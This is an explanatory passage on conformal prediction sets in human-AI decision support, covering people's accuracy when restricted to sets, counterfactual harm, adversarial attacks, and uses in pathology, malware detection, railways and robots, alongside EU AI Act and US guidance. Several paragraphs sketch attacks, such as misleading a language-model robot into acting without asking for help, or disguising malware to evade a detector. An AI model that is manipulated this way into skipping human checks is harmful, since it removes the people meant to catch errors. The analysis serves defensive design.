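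Across all coverage targets worth considering, people were more accurate with the strict version. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone 84.8%.

People do better with the strict version, which makes them choose from the set, as long as sets rarely miss the true label and people are poor at telling when they have. People with the lenient version could also stay within the set, but they sometimes leave it when it contains the true label. In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 sets miss the true label, and people with the lenient version leave the set on 60 inputs. On 15 of these, the set has missed the true label, and people find it 10 times. On the other 45, the set contains the true label, and people would have picked it 30 times if they had stayed. By leaving the set, they gain 10 right answers and lose 30.

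Different people in the experiment also saw the same photographs with sets of different sizes. When the set contained the true label, people were more likely to pick it from a smaller set, except on very easy photographs. This is better evidence that extra labels cause mistakes than a comparison across different photographs, where easier photographs tend to have smaller sets.

There is therefore a best size for the sets. If they are too small, they miss the true label too often, and if they are too large, people pick the wrong one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez developed a way to find the best threshold from people's answers. With 120 calibration photographs there are 120 thresholds to compare, and a simple search would need a separate answer for each. Their method gets more from each answer by making three inferences:

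- A person who picks the true label from one set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contains it.
- A person who fails to pick the true label when it is in the set would also have failed with any larger set.
- Nobody can pick the true label from a set that leaves it out.

One answer then determines the result for at least half of the remaining thresholds, so the search needs about seven answers per round instead of 120. The first two inferences are assumptions about what the same person would have done with a different set, which no experiment can check directly. The method beat the standard search in tests with real answers, which suggests that the assumptions were close enough for this task.

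The threshold it finds makes people most accurate on average. A safety engineer might choose a different one, because missing a no-parking sign lowers average accuracy as much as missing a stop sign.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) extends the idea from labels to actions. In an online game, 1,600 people fought a wildfire on a grid of 100 squares by choosing one burning square at a time to put out. A trained AI player scored every burning square, and people could pick only those that scored close to the best. With the best setting for "close", people did 29.65% better than those with a free choice, meaning the fire reached about 30% fewer squares. They also did 2.31% better than the AI player alone.

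The small gain over the AI player is probably somewhat overestimated, because it comes from the best of about 45 settings. The comparison with people on their own is much more reliable. The action sets were not conformal and did not guarantee that the best action was among them. The whole study cost £5,280, which is cheap by the standards of a medical trial.

### Harm from restricting choices

When a set misses the true label, a person restricted to the set has to give a wrong answer. Someone who recognises a fox can't say so if the system offers only "cat" and "dog". *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses the term "counterfactual harm" for cases where a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system.

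If smaller sets that contain the true label never make a person worse, the harm rate has a simple form:

P(the person is right alone, and the set misses the true label)

Designers can estimate the rate of harmful cases before anyone uses the system. They need only a sample of inputs with their true labels and people's unaided answers. They can then use conformal risk control to keep the rate below a chosen limit, counting each harmful case as a loss of 1 and every other case as 0.

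The harm rate can't exceed the miss rate, since harm requires a miss. How much lower it is depends on whether people and the classifier find the same inputs hard. The restriction does little harm if the classifier's misses are mostly on photographs that people can't identify either. It does a lot of harm when people and the classifier have different weaknesses, which is also when a person's judgement would have been most valuable.

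Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on the noisy photographs with five classifiers. Every threshold that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and there was a trade-off between harm and accuracy. The thresholds that gave the highest accuracy all exceeded a harm limit of 1%. A hospital that adopted the most accurate setting would therefore misdiagnose some patients whom the doctor alone would have diagnosed correctly, but improve the diagnosis of a larger number.

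The simple formula depends on the untestable assumption about what the same person would have done. Straitouri and colleagues also give bounds that need only a testable version, in which smaller sets help on average. But some people can do worse even when the average improves, so the upper bound must also count everyone who was wrong alone and whose set contained the true label. Suppose 770 of 1,000 people are right alone. If the sets miss the true label for 20 of these and contain it for 200 of the other 230, the harm rate is between 2% and 22%. Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between the bounds was often large in practice too.

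An alternative is to let the person go first. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a design in which the person proposes a set of labels and the AI system then revises it. If the person's set contains the true label, the system must keep it with high probability, which directly limits the harm. If the person has missed the true label, the system must add it often enough to be useful.

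If the person and the system go back and forth several times, each revised set can change what the person proposes next. Calibration data collected beforehand then no longer match the person's behaviour. A similar mismatch could develop slowly in any workplace as people learn to rely on the sets or distrust them.

### If the inputs were attacked

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that a person in the loop may be the most robust defence against attacks, because attacked inputs by definition do not fool people. But people in their own study relied heavily on prediction sets, which is a reason for caution. Those given sets chose an answer from the set 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the task, which was close to the coverage rate they had been told. Zhang and colleagues found similar reliance on ordinary photographs, where 90% of the people given sets chose every answer from them.

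If an attack cuts coverage to 30%, as PGD did for one of the networks that Gendler and colleagues tested, and people still pick from the set 95% of the time, their accuracy is at most 35%, because they can be right only when the set contains the true label or they choose a label outside it. People would probably notice that "dog" is an odd answer for a clear picture of a cat, and choose outside the set more often. Nobody in these experiments had to notice such errors, so the size of the effect is unknown.

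Forcing people to choose from the set would remove the defence. If coverage is 30% and no set is empty, nobody can be right more than 30% of the time. People who would have been right 76% of the time alone, as in the study with 2,751 people, would then have a harm rate of at least 46%. The earlier example with 40 misses also reverses, because with 700 misses in 1,000, a person who leaves the set is usually right to do so.

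A robust prediction set with 90% coverage would keep the harm rate at or below 10% for changes within the perturbation radius, but people would have a longer list to read. RCP1's ImageNet sets averaged 34 labels at a radius of 0.25, and people in the labelling experiment started to struggle with sets of about that size. A designer who expects attacks should probably let people choose labels outside the set and record how often they do. A sudden rise would be a warning that takes no extra effort to collect.

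### Hospitals, malware, railways and robots

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the practical impact of conformal methods still lags behind their progress. The best-known applications fit this pattern, since most are tests on stored data.

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson et al., 2022) applies conformal prediction to an AI system that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies. If the prediction set has exactly one label, the system gives a diagnosis. Otherwise it flags the biopsy as unreliable so that a pathologist can examine it. On 794 test biopsies from the same laboratory and scanner as the training data, the system made 14 errors without conformal prediction. With it, the system made one error and flagged 175 biopsies (22%).

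The results on unusual tissue types are a better guide to what happens when the data change. Without conformal prediction, the system made 44 errors, an error rate of 25%. With it, the system made three errors but flagged 80% of the biopsies. It diagnosed only about 36, and roughly one in twelve of those diagnoses was wrong, a much higher error rate than on ordinary tissue. The biopsies came from an archive, and no one was attacking the system.

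A dermatology tool from Google, which is closer to everyday practice, uses a patient's history and skin photographs to suggest several possible conditions. According to Straitouri and colleagues' study of harm, physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This result supports showing clinicians alternatives more than it supports conformal prediction, because a list of likely conditions can help without a coverage guarantee.

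Attackers matter most in malware detection. Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues presented in 2017, checks each decision of a malware classifier before anyone relies on it. It calculates what share of known examples of the predicted class fit that class no better than the new program does. If the share is very low, Transcend rejects the decision, and an analyst can examine the program. The same calculation produces prediction sets, which leave out any label whose share is too low.

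Its successor, Transcendent, comes from *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero and colleagues, 2022), which added faster versions of the check and tested them on five years of Android apps, with the classifier trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. Malware writers had changed their programs over those years to escape detection, so the data includes hostile adaptation, but those writers were not trying to get past Transcendent itself. An attacker who knew about the check could look for changes that make malware resemble typical harmless apps, much as Li's attacker with query access did against the intrusion detector described earlier.

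Andéol and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to the detection of railway signals in pictures taken from the driver's position. Their method outputs a box around the signal instead of a set of labels. It adds a margin to each box so that the box contains the whole signal at a chosen rate, and a later part of the system can then read the signal. This test also used stored images without an attacker, and it didn't cover the step at which a train would brake.

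Robots make the most direct use of set size. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023), a language model proposes several next steps for a robot, and conformal prediction narrows these to a prediction set. The robot carries out the step if only one remains, and asks a person for help if several do. For example, if a person tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and the table has a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which bowl they mean. Ren and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on real robots, and measured how often the robot completed its task and how often it needed help.

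Nobody in those tests tried to mislead the robot, for example by putting a false label on the metal bowl. An attacker who made the wrong step look like the only option would get the robot to act without asking. An attacker who made several steps look plausible would make it ask constantly, a smaller case of the reviewer overload discussed earlier.

### What the rules ask

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used to choose who gets a job interview, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, their defences must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not mention prediction sets or specify a coverage level or perturbation radius.

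These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other European safety laws cover.

A robust prediction set could still help a company show that it meets Article 15, because it has a stated radius and a coverage rate that an auditor can test. The article also requires companies to declare their accuracy measures in the instructions for use, and coverage could be one of them. But the guarantee would meet only a small part of the requirement, since it doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign or a change larger than the radius.

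Forced choice may conflict with a different part of the Act, Article 14 on human oversight. Under this article, the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to disregard or override its output, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. A system that accepts only labels from the set is hard to reconcile with that, even if it makes people more accurate on average. The designer could add an override, but the experiment with the "Other" option suggests that this would reduce accuracy.

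The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published an updated taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. It is a voluntary reference that gives companies and regulators common terms for evasion, poisoning and other attacks. It highlights three kinds of defence against evasion: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. Prediction sets are not among them, although robust prediction sets rely on smoothing or verification for their guarantees.

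In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on medical device software that uses AI. It lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats manufacturers should consider, but does not prescribe prediction sets as a defense. A manufacturer that used prediction sets would have to show that they work for its device. The trials described above would give limited support, because they tested members of the public on everyday images and text, and a regulator would want evidence from clinicians working with real cases.
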